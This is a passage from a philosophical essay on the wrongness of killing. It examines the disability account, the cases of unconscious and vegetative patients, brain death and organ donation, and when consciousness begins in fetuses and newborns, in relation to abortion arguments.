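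Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller then change the story so that Betty survives and stays conscious but has no control over her body, her thoughts or her experiences. Colours and shapes appear at random in her visual field. She cannot think about anyone or even try to. She feels no pain and takes no pleasure in anything that goes on in her mind. People with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, can still direct their thoughts, so Betty is worse off than they are.

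They judge that Betty is no better off than if she were dead or permanently unconscious, and one of them finds it plausible that she is worse off. If she is no better off, total disability takes everything of value from a person that death would take. Abe's shooting Betty is wrong because it disables her, whether or not it also kills her or ends her consciousness.

Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to blind, deafen or paralyse people without a good reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller argue that once we have the rule "Do not disable", we don't need a separate basic rule against killing, since almost every killing disables its victim. They suggest that "Do not kill" may still be useful to teach even though it is not quite what matters, just as parents tell a child not to cross the street without an adult and leave out exceptions such as being chased by a tiger.

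They also argue that nobody really thinks life as such is sacred, because weeds are alive and people pull them up without qualms. In their view, we protect humans and sentient animals because they have abilities that weeds lack. However, humans and sentient animals are also conscious, while weeds are not, so this comparison does not favour abilities over consciousness.

### Taking away pleasure and pain

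The case of Betty depends on the stipulation that she has no pleasure or pain. Without it, we could not tell whether her condition was bad because she controlled nothing or because her experiences were unpleasant. But the stipulation also removes most of what makes consciousness worth having. People who think killing is wrong because it ends a conscious life do not usually think a random display of colours is valuable. Marquis, for example, would say that Betty has no valuable future to lose, since she will have no enjoyments, activities or relationships. Our reaction to Betty therefore fits the deprivation account and the disability account equally well.

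Suppose instead that Betty still controls nothing but feels warm contentment for most of each day, and will do so for another 40 years. She has no abilities to lose, but killing her now seems to take a great deal from her. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller accept that pleasant consciousness without any ability is valuable, and that killing Betty could therefore be wrong even though she is totally disabled. But if the loss of pleasure can make it wrong to kill this Betty, it must also be part of what is wrong with killing the rest of us, since we have pleasure to lose too. That conflicts with their claim that nothing is bad about killing except disabling.

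They are also unclear about whether feeling counts as an ability. They list it among the things a dead person can no longer do, and call it an ability that humans share with sentient animals. But if having experiences is an ability, the conscious Betty still has one and is not totally disabled. If it isn't, someone could turn Clara into a zombie without disabling her at all. Many people would think this as bad for her as death, and a rule against disabling could not explain why.

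In *Killing and disabling*, McMahan suggests a simple solution, which is to prefer a rule against harming. Disabling is only one kind of harm. If you cause someone mild chronic pain for the rest of her life, she keeps all her abilities but is less comfortable when she uses them. If one rule is better than two, a rule against harming could replace the rules against both killing and disabling, and it could also protect the contented Betty. This would bring Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller back to something like Marquis's view.

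### Victims with fewer abilities

McMahan's main objection to the disability account is about equality. He grants that in one respect it treats victims more equally than an account based on harm does. If a 20-year-old with 50 years left and a 60-year-old with ten years left have the same abilities, killing one is as wrong as killing the other, because both would lose the same abilities. But the account also implies that the more disabled someone already is, the less wrong it is to kill her. On this account, it might even be permissible to kill a person with very few abilities if her organs would save someone with many.

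Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller foresaw a version of this objection. They suggest that:

- people might have equal value once their abilities pass a minimal threshold;
- equality and justice might forbid treating people differently;
- it may be impossible in practice to compare people's abilities;
- we might have a duty to honour abilities rather than to promote them;
- the unequal implications might turn out to be less unpalatable than they look.

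McMahan replies that the appeals to a threshold, to justice and to honouring abilities all explain the wrong of killing by something other than the loss of abilities. He adds that we ought to respect persons, not abilities. In his view, appealing to the difficulty of comparing people does not help with those who have multiple and profound disabilities, and the difficulty might disappear if our methods of measurement improved. He would like to see an argument for accepting the implications of Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller's view, but they do not give one.

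They also say that adding a rule against killing would not solve the problem, because the theory would still contain the rule against disabling. This is only partly right. If killing any person is gravely wrong in itself, then killing a profoundly disabled woman is gravely wrong too, and it makes only a small difference that she has fewer abilities to lose.

In their reply, *Killing versus totally disabling*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller (2012) reject the cruder reading that they see nothing wrong with killing people, which they attribute to the American broadcaster Glenn Beck among others. They hold that killing is almost always wrong, including killing profoundly disabled people, who still have many valuable abilities. Their one surprising conclusion is that, special circumstances aside, it is not wrong to kill a human being who is totally disabled. This answers anyone who thought they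 would permit killing disabled people in general. But their account still implies that such killings are *less* wrong, which was McMahan's complaint.

Like McMahan, DeGrazia (2013), in *On the wrongness of killing*, accepts their view that donors of vital organs need not already be dead. He thinks this practical conclusion is better justified than their account of killing. Among other things, he disagrees with their attempt to reduce disrespect for a victim's autonomy to the harm of losing autonomy. The case of a dying patient who refuses euthanasia counts against this reduction, because killing him would override his choice even if he were about to lose the ability to choose anyway.

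### "Total" and "irreversible"

In *'Total disability' and the wrongness of killing*, Omelianchuk argues that "total disability" is ambiguous. A lower-order ability is one you can use now, such as hearing. A higher-order ability is the ability to have a lower-order one. If Betty goes deaf and an implant restores her hearing, she had the higher-order ability even while deaf. Omelianchuk imagines future devices that restore her sight, movement and finally memory and consciousness in the same way.

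He says that if total disability includes the loss of every higher-order ability, Betty no longer exists, and total disability is the same as death. If it includes only the loss of lower-order abilities, she is still a person, and killing her takes something more from her. He thinks higher-order abilities must count towards being a person, because otherwise patients would stop being persons under anaesthesia and become persons again when they woke.

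Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller can answer the point about anaesthesia because, on their account, total disability has to be irreversible. Omelianchuk's example of Smith and Jones is harder for them. Both men are in identical comas, but only Smith lives where doctors can reverse his condition. It would be strange if flying Jones to Smith's hospital turned him back into a person. The example shows that a curable patient still has something to lose, but not that Betty does if nobody can ever repair her brain. To show that she does, Omelianchuk relies on the view that every human being has a rational nature that no injury short of death can remove, a view that the case of infants with anencephaly makes hard to accept.

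Driver is broadly sympathetic to the disability account, but she finds a puzzle in the word "irreversible". Suppose a doctor has 1,000 totally disabled patients and one dose of a medicine that would cure any one of them. While she keeps the dose, each patient's condition is reversible. If she gives it to one patient, the condition of the other 999 becomes irreversible, and she seems to have done to them what a killer does, though she seems to have killed nobody if she never uses it.

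One could avoid this result by asking whether a condition *will* be reversed, rather than whether it can be. Karhu's examples of the revival drug suggest that this is what matters when someone causes the condition. On this test, the doctor who cures one patient leaves the other 999 no worse off than if she had kept the dose. But the test gives the wrong answer about a patient who is already disabled. If doctors could cure him but have decided not to, his condition will never be reversed, so the test implies that killing him does him no wrong.

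Driver mentions two other reasons for not killing the totally disabled. One resembles Kant's argument about cruelty to animals. Someone who mistreats a breathing human body may come to treat other people worse, though Driver says that whether this happens is an empirical question. The other is that Betty may once have had wishes about what others would do to her body, and going against them may harm her even if she can no longer wish for anything. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller agree that it would be wrong to kill Betty if she had left instructions to keep her alive. They compare this to cremating someone who asked to be buried, which is wrong but nothing like murder. The comparison is easier to accept if Betty is permanently unconscious than if she still sees colours.

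## Killing someone who is unconscious

Suppose the killer comes for Clara while she is in dreamless sleep, under an anaesthetic, or in a coma from which she will recover. Killing her is as wrong as it would be if she were awake, yet she is having no experiences. Anyone who explains the wrong by appealing to consciousness has to say which fact about it matters. There are four main candidates:

- *Future experience.* Clara will have valuable experiences if nobody kills her, as Marquis emphasises.
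- *Capacity.* Her brain can still support consciousness, which is what matters to Ebert and on the embodied mind account.
- *Stored states.* She still believes that Paris is in France and still wants to finish her book, as Boonin's dispositional desires suggest.
- *Past experience.* She has been conscious before.

All four facts are true of Clara, so ordinary sleep cannot show which explanation is right. We can test the explanations with rarer cases, in which some of the four facts are not true.

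| Victim | Will have experiences | Has the capacity now | Has stored beliefs and desires | Has been conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, asleep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sleeper who will die before waking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient who will wake with no memories or old traits | Yes | Depends on the injury | No | Yes |
| A child born unconscious who will gain consciousness after treatment | Yes | Depends on the cause | No | No |

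### A sleeper who will never wake

In an example from *Memories without Survival*, two brothers, Hypnos and Thanatos, go to bed at midnight. Thanatos has a heart attack and dies quickly. Hypnos falls into a dreamless sleep, and at dawn his heart fails too. Both had their last experience at midnight, but Hypnos seems to have existed until dawn. If so, he did not need future experiences to go on existing.

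Suppose someone smothers Hypnos at three in the morning, when he would have died at dawn without regaining consciousness. The killer takes no experience from him, so on Marquis's account Hypnos loses nothing. Karhu's argument also suggests that the killing makes almost no difference to what would have happened anyway. Most people would still call it murder. Marquis can reply that the killer is wicked because they expected to take decades of life from Hypnos, but that reply fails if the killer is a doctor who knows that Hypnos will die at dawn. The capacity explanation handles this case better, because Hypnos is still a conscious subject. So does the view that killing him is wrong because it disregards his wish to live.

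### A patient who wakes as a stranger

Lee's patient, who will wake from a coma with no memories or skills, is a problem for anyone who explains the wrong of killing unconscious people by their stored beliefs and desires. Friberg-Fernros (2023), in *On The Problem of Defending Basic Equality*, adds that the doctors might know exactly when he will wake. If he has a claim on us only while he has a point of view or can reason, it would be permissible for surgeons to take his organs a minute before he wakes but not a minute after. Friberg-Fernros finds this implausible and concludes that the patient matters throughout because of his rational nature, but the patient's future would explain this equally well.

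Friberg-Fernros also argues that past consciousness cannot be the reason it is wrong to kill the patient, just as having once been mayor does not entitle someone to the benefits of the office. But a former mayor may draw a pension, and unconscious people keep their property and are still owed what they were promised. Those claims have explanations, though. The mayor, for example, earned his pension by working. Anyone who thinks that past consciousness gives a lasting claim to life has to explain why, and why the claim should lapse for a patient who will never wake.

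Lovering defends the importance of stored states by distinguishing two kinds of potential. An ordinary coma patient already has beliefs and hopes, so he has the *second-order* potential to wake up as someone psychologically continuous with his present self. An embryo has only the *first-order* potential to acquire a mind and then become continuous with its later self. Lovering compares waking up as a complete stranger to being reincarnated as a fly that remembers nothing of your life, in which case you would have no selfish reason to care what happens to the fly.

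If Lovering is right, killing Lee's patient during the coma takes almost nothing from him. But soon after waking, the patient would have simple feelings and wants, as a newborn does, and Lovering thinks newborns have a future of value. So killing him then would be seriously wrong. It is hard to believe that waking up makes such a big difference when the life ahead of him is the same.

An experiment suggests that people do not think memory loss ends our obligations to someone. In *The moral self and moral duties*, participants imagined that their partner and a stranger had swapped brains, and that they could save only one patient. When the partner's brain was unchanged, 81% chose to save the patient who had it, compared with 86% when it had lost its memories and 67% when it had lost its moral conscience. In the last case, 23% chose to save neither. The experiment is only indirect evidence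 about Lee's patient, who loses both memories and moral character, because participants were choosing whether to rescue someone they loved, and the brain without memories kept its moral character.

The capacity explanation has different implications for different injuries. If the patient's brain is intact but temporarily inactive, he keeps the capacity for consciousness and killing him is wrong. If the part of his brain that supports consciousness must regrow, he is like Stratton-Lake's John, and a follower of McMahan has to say that nobody is there during those months.

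### A child who has never been conscious

Braddock (2025) notes in *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal* that some babies are born in a vegetative state and can gain consciousness after further development and therapy. He finds it hard to believe that they have no right to life until then. Extremely premature babies raise a similar problem. Friberg-Fernros (2017), in *Clashes of consensus*, cites Hugo Lagercrantz's conclusion that babies born before 25 weeks are probably not conscious at birth. Friberg-Fernros adds that doctors could anaesthetise a fetus before it first became conscious and keep it unconscious until after the birth.

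These babies' futures can explain why it would be wrong to kill them, but past experience and stored desires cannot. The capacity explanation covers the anaesthetised baby if its brain is developed enough to support consciousness and only the drug keeps it unconscious, but not a baby whose brain must develop further before it can be conscious. On the embodied mind account, treating that second baby brings someone into existence rather than saving someone.

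Defenders of these accounts have several replies. Boonin recommends drawing the line cautiously, because we do not know exactly when consciousness begins. This protects most premature babies, but Friberg-Fernros answers that anaesthesia would remove the doubt. McMahan thinks that killing a newborn is less wrong than killing an adult, so he may accept the result.

Lovering could say that potential alone is not enough. Scientists could in principle clone a person from almost any cell in your body, so if first-order potential gave a cell a valuable future, killing cells by scratching your nose would be like mass murder. A cell needs far more outside help than a baby does, but Lovering doubts that this matters and borrows an example from McMahan. Suppose we discovered that dogs had always had an inborn potential to become rational, which nobody had ever brought out. We would owe respect to any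 dog that became rational, but we would not conclude that killing ordinary dogs had always been as bad as murder.

Marquis can agree about the dogs, since a dog that nobody will help has no such future to lose. He can also deny that a skin cell is the same individual as the clone. But if a dog's future depends on whether anyone will help it, so does the baby's. A hospital could then remove the main reason against killing the baby by refusing to treat it. To avoid this, Marquis needs to count the future that the baby could have with the treatment we ought to give it. But then we must know what we owe the baby before we can say what it would lose.

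### Patients who will never be conscious again

*Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* describes several conditions that doctors distinguish. A patient in a *coma* is neither awake nor aware. A patient in a *vegetative state*, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, sleeps and wakes and may move by reflex, but shows no awareness. A patient in a *minimally conscious state* sometimes does things too complex to be reflexes, such as moving a finger when asked.

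Recovery from a vegetative state is very unlikely after 12 months if a physical injury caused it, or after three months if something else did. Doctors often call the state permanent after that, according to *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients* (Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues, 2009). A *brain-dead* patient has irreversibly lost all brain function, although her heart may keep beating while a ventilator supplies oxygen.

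If Clara is in one of these conditions and will never be conscious again, Marquis thinks ending her life takes nothing of value from her. A classical utilitarian would consider only the effects on other people. Ebert and McMahan would ask whether her brain still has the capacity for consciousness. If it does not, they think she has already ceased to exist.

People who base a person's worth on her rational nature think killing her while she is unconscious is as wrong as killing her while she is conscious, because the human organism is still alive. This does not mean that doctors must always keep her alive. Friberg-Fernros distinguishes between deliberately attacking a life and failing to preserve it. If we could save only one of two ten-year-olds, one conscious and the other unconscious, he thinks we might be justified in saving the conscious one, but not in killing the other to do so.

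### What she wanted

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued that people have rights because they are conscious and have plans, a sense of self and a stake in their own futures. Marquis replies with the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman diagnosed as being in a permanent vegetative state. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court opened the way for her father to have her ventilator removed. The court relied on her right to privacy, although it knew she was permanently unconscious. Marquis concludes that having rights cannot require consciousness.

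He then considers a weaker claim, that a being has rights only if it has certain psychological traits at some time in its life. This covers Quinlan and people who are temporarily unconscious, but it also covers normal fetuses, so it does not help Feinberg defend abortion. Feinberg could instead require a being to have already had the traits. That would cover Quinlan and exclude fetuses, but also exclude the child who has never been conscious.

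The Quinlan case is weaker evidence than Marquis suggests. The court let other people refuse treatment on her behalf, which is rather like carrying out a will. We respect wills because of what the dead person wanted, without thinking that a corpse has interests. Similarly, the right to refuse treatment may have belonged to the woman Quinlan had been, so the ruling does not show that killing her would have violated a right to life.

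Past wishes matter most if killing is wrong because it fails to respect a person's choices. On that view, doctors have a reason to follow Clara's instructions whether she asked them to keep her alive or to let her die. On Marquis's account alone, neither instruction matters. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that few people have considered what they would want in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, so their families often have to guess.

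### Patients who only seem unconscious

All of this assumes that the diagnosis of unconsciousness is right. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain responded to each instruction much as healthy volunteers' brains did, as *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts. Doctors call it *cognitive motor dissociation* when a patient can follow an instruction mentally but cannot show it by moving.

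Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for signs of command-following in the brain activity of 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Staff first tested each patient's responses at the bedside. Within a week, they asked the patient to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, and recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did so on at least one of the recordings.

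The 241 included minimally conscious patients who showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, so the result does not mean that a quarter of vegetative patients are conscious. The study's percentages imply that about 140 of the 241 appeared to be in a coma or vegetative state, and that about 28 of those, or one in five, followed instructions. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 review, gives a figure of up to one in four for vegetative patients, which looks a little high by comparison.

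The recordings also miss many people who can follow instructions. Of the 112 patients who responded at the bedside, only 43, or 38%, passed the scanner or EEG test. Hidden awareness may therefore be more common among the patients studied than the tests showed. But the proportion ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, and the researchers did not choose patients at random, so nobody knows how common it is among all unresponsive patients.

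It is also unclear how much these patients experience. Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether the brain responds automatically, the patient is minimally conscious, or she is fully aware but unable to move. An automatic response is less likely in the larger study, because its tasks required patients to understand language and pay attention for several minutes.

Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, apply a view like Levy's to these patients. On this view, a patient's welfare matters if she has experiences, but she has the full moral status of a person only if she also has a sophisticated form of access consciousness. Ebert would disagree.

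Both sides in disputes about vegetative patients usually assume that evidence of consciousness is a strong reason to keep someone alive. Kahane and Savulescu (2009), in *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness*, argue that phenomenal consciousness does not by itself make a life worth living. They argue that it may even give us stronger reasons to let a patient die, because a conscious patient, unlike one who feels nothing, can suffer, perhaps for years, without being able to tell anyone.

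Marquis's account has the same implication, but we know very little about what such lives are like. Wilkinson and colleagues compare complete paralysis with solitary confinement, but they also cite a survey in which people with locked-in syndrome rated their mental wellbeing about as high as healthy people of the same age did. Those people could communicate, unlike a patient whom everyone believes to be unconscious. Such a patient may first need a way to answer questions, since her current wishes are better evidence of whether her life is worth living than other people's guesses are.

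### Brain death

Most donors of vital organs are brain dead, so surgeons obey the dead donor rule only if brain death is death. The standard argument for equating the two is that the brain keeps the body working as a single organism, and without it the body soon stops functioning. In 1981 an American presidential commission wrote that the vital functions of a brain-dead body could usually be sustained for no more than several days.

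In *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021) argue that the evidence has refuted this. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon described 161 brain-dead patients whose bodies had survived for at least a week, seven of them for more than six months. One boy lost all brain function from meningitis at age four, and his heart beat for another 20 years, mostly at home on a ventilator. An autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue. Brain-dead bodies have healed wounds, fought infections, gone through puberty and carried pregnancies until the baby could survive. Joffe and colleagues conclude that these bodies are living human organisms.

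A defender of brain death could say that the person has died because she will never be conscious again. This fits the embodied mind account, but it also implies that many patients in a permanent vegetative state have died, even though they breathe on their own. Few people are willing to bury someone who is still breathing. McMahan can avoid the conclusion that these patients may be buried by saying that the person has ceased to exist while her organism lives on.

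The American philosopher Robert Veatch proposed instead that death is the irreversible loss of moral status, which he based on the combination of a body and consciousness. *Death as the extinction of the source of value* argues that Veatch does not fully justify this basis. His definition also cannot help us decide whether killing a patient would wrong her, because we would need to know that already to tell whether she was dead.

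### Whether donors must be dead

In *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012) separate two principles within the dead donor rule: that surgeons should not remove organs before death, and that doctors should not kill patients. They propose an exception for patients in intensive care whose doctors and families have already decided to withdraw life support. Under this exception, a patient could choose in advance to die through the removal of his organs.

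Their example of current practice is the case of Ruben Navarro, a 25-year-old Californian with a severe brain injury whose mother had agreed to donation. He died eight hours after doctors withdrew life support, too late for surgeons to use any of his organs. In Britain, about 5,000 people a year died in intensive care units after doctors withdrew or withheld treatment, and about 450 died for lack of an organ.

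Most theories of killing give little support to the dead donor rule when an organ donor is permanently unconscious and has consented. On Marquis's view, the donor would lose nothing. An embodied mind theorist would say that nobody is there to kill if the capacity for consciousness has gone. Quinn would point to the donor's permission, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller would say that a totally disabled donor has no abilities left to lose. A utilitarian would approve of taking the organs as long as the practice did not frighten people away from hospitals or donation.

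Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent human being has to keep the rule that donors must be dead before their vital organs are removed. If Joffe and colleagues are right about brain death, that person must also object to many of the transplants hospitals already carry out. Joffe and colleagues would rather abandon the rule and change the consent process and the laws on killing.

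The evidence of hidden awareness gives everyone a reason to be cautious, especially about taking organs from vegetative patients. If one in five of them might be conscious, a policy that assumed death would not harm any of them would sometimes kill someone who had a great deal to lose. This does not show that every donor must be dead, but diagnoses of permanent unconsciousness would need to be much more reliable before surgeons acted on them.

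### How moral views affect judgments of death

*Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* (Nair-Collins and Gerend, 2015) tested whether people decide that a donor is dead partly because they approve of taking his organs. In the first experiment, 219 Americans read about John, who is irreversibly unconscious after a car accident and needs a ventilator to breathe. In one version, John has a donor card and his family agrees to donation. In the other, he and his family have refused, and a racist surgeon secretly takes his organs. John's physical condition is the same in both.

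In the second experiment, 267 people read about an unidentified homeless man with the same injuries. In one version, his guardian agrees to donation. In the other, the guardian refuses and the surgeon takes the organs to earn a bonus. The table shows the share of people who agreed with each statement when they had to answer yes or no.

| | John, organs taken with permission | John, organs taken against his wishes | Homeless man, with permission | Homeless man, without permission |
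|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was already dead | 69% | 34% | 54% | 35% |
| The surgeon caused his death | 20% | 62% | 33% | 66% |

People who disapproved of euthanasia were also less likely to say that the patient was already dead, whichever version they read. Nair-Collins and Gerend suggest that people may reach the factual conclusion that supports their moral view. They also raise the possibility, taken from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, that the ordinary concept of death is partly moral.

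The stories did not mention brain death, and many readers may have been unsure whether a man in John's condition counts as alive. But uncertainty alone would not explain the difference between the versions, since readers were randomly assigned to them and all had the same medical facts. The experiments suggest that the dead donor rule may restrain people less than it appears to, if those who already approve of taking the organs are more inclined to believe that the donor has died. They do not show that doctors diagnose death in this way, or that brain death is not death.

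## Killing embryos, fetuses and newborns

On several accounts of why killing is wrong, a human being has no claim to life until it can have experiences. Applying these accounts to embryos, fetuses and newborns requires knowing when consciousness begins, and researchers' estimates range from early pregnancy to around the first birthday.

### When consciousness begins

A fetus cannot report what it feels, but researchers can measure its movements, changes in its heart rate and, to a limited extent, its brain activity. They can also test premature babies of the same age. Any conclusion about whether experience accompanies these responses is an inference that depends on a theory about which parts of the brain produce experience.

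The most common theory is that experience needs the cortex, the outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, which receives sensory signals mainly through the thalamus, a relay deep inside the brain. Fibres from the thalamus connect to the cortex at about 24 weeks of pregnancy, counted from the woman's last period, which is about two weeks before conception. According to *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, activity in the two regions synchronises mostly between 29 and 31 weeks, and researchers generally place robust awareness at about 28 to 32 weeks or later.

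Studies of pain give some support to a late date. The neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald, presenting a 2022 review by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, reports that before 33 weeks premature babies move and grimace in the same way whether a doctor pricks their heel or touches it lightly. The review concludes that pain is unlikely before then. But the babies might still feel something in both cases, even though they react in the same way.

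The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire once suggested, according to *Fetal Pain*, that a response worth calling pain requires about 12 months of brain development after birth. Braddock reports that he now thinks a fetus could feel pain as early as 12 weeks into pregnancy, although he supports abortion rights. People who think fetal pain begins early often point to the subplate, a temporary layer of neurons beneath the cortex. According to *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, the first fibres from the thalamus reach this region between 12 and 18 weeks.

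Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, think that experience starts in the upper brainstem, the top of the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord, and not in the cortex. They think its most basic form is feeling, such as hunger or pain. On their model, the reticular activating system keeps the brain awake, and a small region called the periaqueductal gray makes being awake feel good or bad. In several mammal species, extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray removes nearly every sign of consciousness. Sal-Sarria and colleagues also cite children with hydranencephaly, who lack cerebral hemispheres but, in Shewmon's reports, respond to pain, prefer some music and distinguish familiar people from strangers.

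The two theories disagree about the mechanism of consciousness but give similar dates for its start, even though the brainstem matures before the cortex. Sal-Sarria and colleagues find no behavioural sign of mental activity before 12 weeks and only weak evidence at 15. Structured electrical activity appears at around 24 weeks, and the fetus alternates between quiet and active sleep by 28. They conclude that the rudiments of consciousness may emerge towards the end of the second trimester, and that consciousness most likely begins in the third trimester, from 28 weeks.

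Fetal behaviour becomes more specific over the same period. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of carrot or kale powder. Ultrasound scans at 32 and 36 weeks showed more laugh-like faces in the carrot group and more cry-like faces in the kale group. About three weeks after birth, the babies reacted more positively to the smell they had been exposed to in the womb. Reissland takes such results as evidence of elements of consciousness, though she grants that intentional actions are hard to distinguish from reflexes. The experiment measured discrimination and memory, and a brain may be capable of both without awareness.

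The main proposals for when consciousness or pain first becomes possible are these:

| Proposed date | Reason |
|---|---|
| 12 to 18 weeks of pregnancy | Fibres from the thalamus reach the region beneath the cortex |
| About 24 weeks | The fibres reach the cortex |
| 28 weeks or later | The thalamus and cortex work together, or the brainstem systems near maturity |
| Birth | A surge of noradrenaline wakes the brain |
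| The first birthday or later | The child acquires mental abilities that some theories require |

*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers 2026) reports answers from 247 people who attended two conferences in 2025. Of these, 75% thought that newborns are typically conscious. Asked when consciousness begins, 13% said before 24 weeks of pregnancy, 44% later in pregnancy, 10% at birth and 19% after birth, while the rest were undecided. Only about a fifth of the registered participants replied, so the survey is a rough guide even to specialist opinion. It does suggest that only a minority think consciousness begins as late as the first birthday.

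### Four stages

The table shows what the main accounts imply about whether killing wrongs the embryo, fetus or newborn itself. The entries apply to cases where the victim would otherwise develop normally.

| Account | Early embryo | Fetus before consciousness | Conscious fetus | Newborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a valuable future (Marquis) | Grave wrong, if it is the same individual as the later adult | Same | Grave wrong | Grave wrong |
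| Time-relative interests (McMahan) | Nobody to wrong | Nobody to wrong | Lesser wrong | Lesser wrong, though usually greater than before birth |
| Right to life for the self-conscious (Tooley) | No right | No right | No right | No right |
| Corrected desires (Boonin) | No right | No right | Full right, once the cortex is active | Full right |
| Total welfare | Loss of a happy life, as in not conceiving | Same | Same, plus any pain | Same, plus any pain |
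| Equal worth of conscious subjects (Ebert) | No such worth | No such worth | As wrong as killing an adult | As wrong as killing an adult |
| Rational nature (Lee and George) | As wrong as killing an adult | Same | Same | Same |
| Loss of abilities (Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller) | No abilities to lose | Few if any | Few | Few |

**The early embryo.** An embryo a few days old has no brain, so only its future or its human nature could give it a strong claim to life. McMahan (2013), in *Infanticide and moral consistency*, points out that about two thirds of conceptions end in natural death before birth, yet no scientifically advanced society spends more than a tiny part of its medical research budget on preventing this. If embryos had the same claim to life as adults, these deaths would be among the worst medical disasters we know of. Lee and George can reply that we may be neglecting embryos,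 and that failing to prevent a natural death differs from killing. Marquis can add that many of the embryos that die had chromosomal faults that left them no good future. These are fair replies, but the neglect is hard to explain if people believe that an embryo's death is as bad as a child's.

**The fetus before consciousness.** By the middle of pregnancy a fetus looks human and moves. Tooley argues that neither fact matters in itself, since completely paralysed adults have a right to life and so would Martians who looked nothing like us. On accounts that require consciousness, then, a fetus of 18 weeks has no stronger claim to life than an embryo. McMahan raises a difficult case for these accounts, including his own. Suppose that doctors learn to keep babies alive from 20 weeks, before consciousness is possible. Many people who would allow an abortion at 20 weeks for a serious defect would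 recoil from killing the same being in an incubator, but the embodied mind account implies that neither act wrongs anyone.

**The conscious fetus.** Becoming conscious makes the greatest difference on Ebert's account, because a fetus that had no special worth then has as much as you. On McMahan's account, someone begins to exist when the fetus becomes conscious, but their tie to their future is so weak that the wrong of killing them increases only gradually. Tooley thinks a fetus that can feel may have a right not to suffer, but not a right to life.

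Birth seems to make no difference to the claim. Tooley imagines a fetus that learns a language in the womb, and it would surely have a right to life before it was born. McMahan cites a 2003 American law that forbids killing a fetus during a breech delivery if any part of its trunk past the navel is outside the woman's body, though nothing about the fetus changes when its navel appears. The ability to survive outside the womb also seems a poor dividing line, because it depends on technology. In the United States, a fetus could survive from about 28 weeks in 1973 and 23 weeks in 1992, and some babies have since survived birth at a little under 22 weeks.

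Whether abortion wrongs the fetus does not settle whether a woman may have an abortion. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that a right to life does not include a right to use another person's body. In her example, you wake to find an unconscious violinist connected to you, and you may disconnect him even though he will die. Braddock replies that abortion usually kills the fetus, whereas disconnecting the violinist lets him die. Tooley suggests that a just society could forbid abortion and compensate the woman, since nobody can compensate a dead fetus. This assumes that money could make up for an unwanted pregnancy. McMahan accepts for the sake of argument that a woman may refuse the use of her body, but notes that once a fetus can survive outside the womb, her refusal normally justifies removing it alive rather than killing it.

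### Whether potential gives a claim now

A fetus cannot reason or plan, but it will normally learn to. Under what Tooley calls the *potentiality principle*, if some property gives adults a right to life, then any organism that will acquire that property in the normal course of its development already has that right.

Joel Feinberg objected that a potential holder of an office does not have its powers. At six, Jimmy Carter was a potential president, but he had no claim to command the army. The example shows that potential does not always give someone the rights that go with what they may become. But some claims do seem to depend on potential. Carter had a claim to schooling at six partly because he would grow into an adult who needed it.

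Tooley's own argument is about a kitten:

1. Suppose that a chemical, injected into a kitten's brain, would make it grow into a cat that could think and talk as well as an adult human. Such a cat would have a right to life.
2. It would still not be seriously wrong to leave an ordinary newborn kitten uninjected and kill it instead.
3. If it is not seriously wrong to refrain from starting a process, it is not seriously wrong to stop the process before it produces its result, given the same motive and little effort either way.
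4. So if someone injects a kitten by accident, it is not seriously wrong to stop the change before it gives the kitten a right to life, whether with an antidote or by killing the kitten.
5. A human fetus has the same potential as the injected kitten. It has merely had that potential from the beginning, which makes no moral difference.
6. So if killing a fetus is seriously wrong, its potential cannot be the reason.

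Tooley's argument depends mainly on the third premise, which he calls the *moral symmetry principle*. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than failing to save. Tooley answers that this judgment reflects differences in motive and effort. Suppose Jones wants Smith dead. In one case Jones shoots him. In another Jones notices that a bomb is about to kill Smith, is glad to be spared the trouble, and doesn't warn him. Tooley thinks that Jones acts about equally badly in both cases.

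Even if Tooley is right about Jones, it is not clear that his principle covers the kitten. Smith has a right to life in both cases, but whether the injected kitten has one is in dispute. Tooley also limits the principle to processes in which only the final result matters morally. Someone who thinks potential matters morally will say that something else matters once the change is under way, because there is now an individual with a great deal to lose. Marquis could say the same, since the injected kitten has a future like ours and an ordinary kitten does not.

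A drug that would painlessly keep a healthy newborn at the mental level of a newborn for life is a harder problem for Tooley. His argument seems to imply that giving a baby this drug would wrong it no more seriously than failing to give a kitten an injection that would make it develop into a person. He could say that the drug deprives no person of anything, because no person ever comes to exist. That is consistent, but most people would think that whoever gave the drug had done something terrible to the baby.

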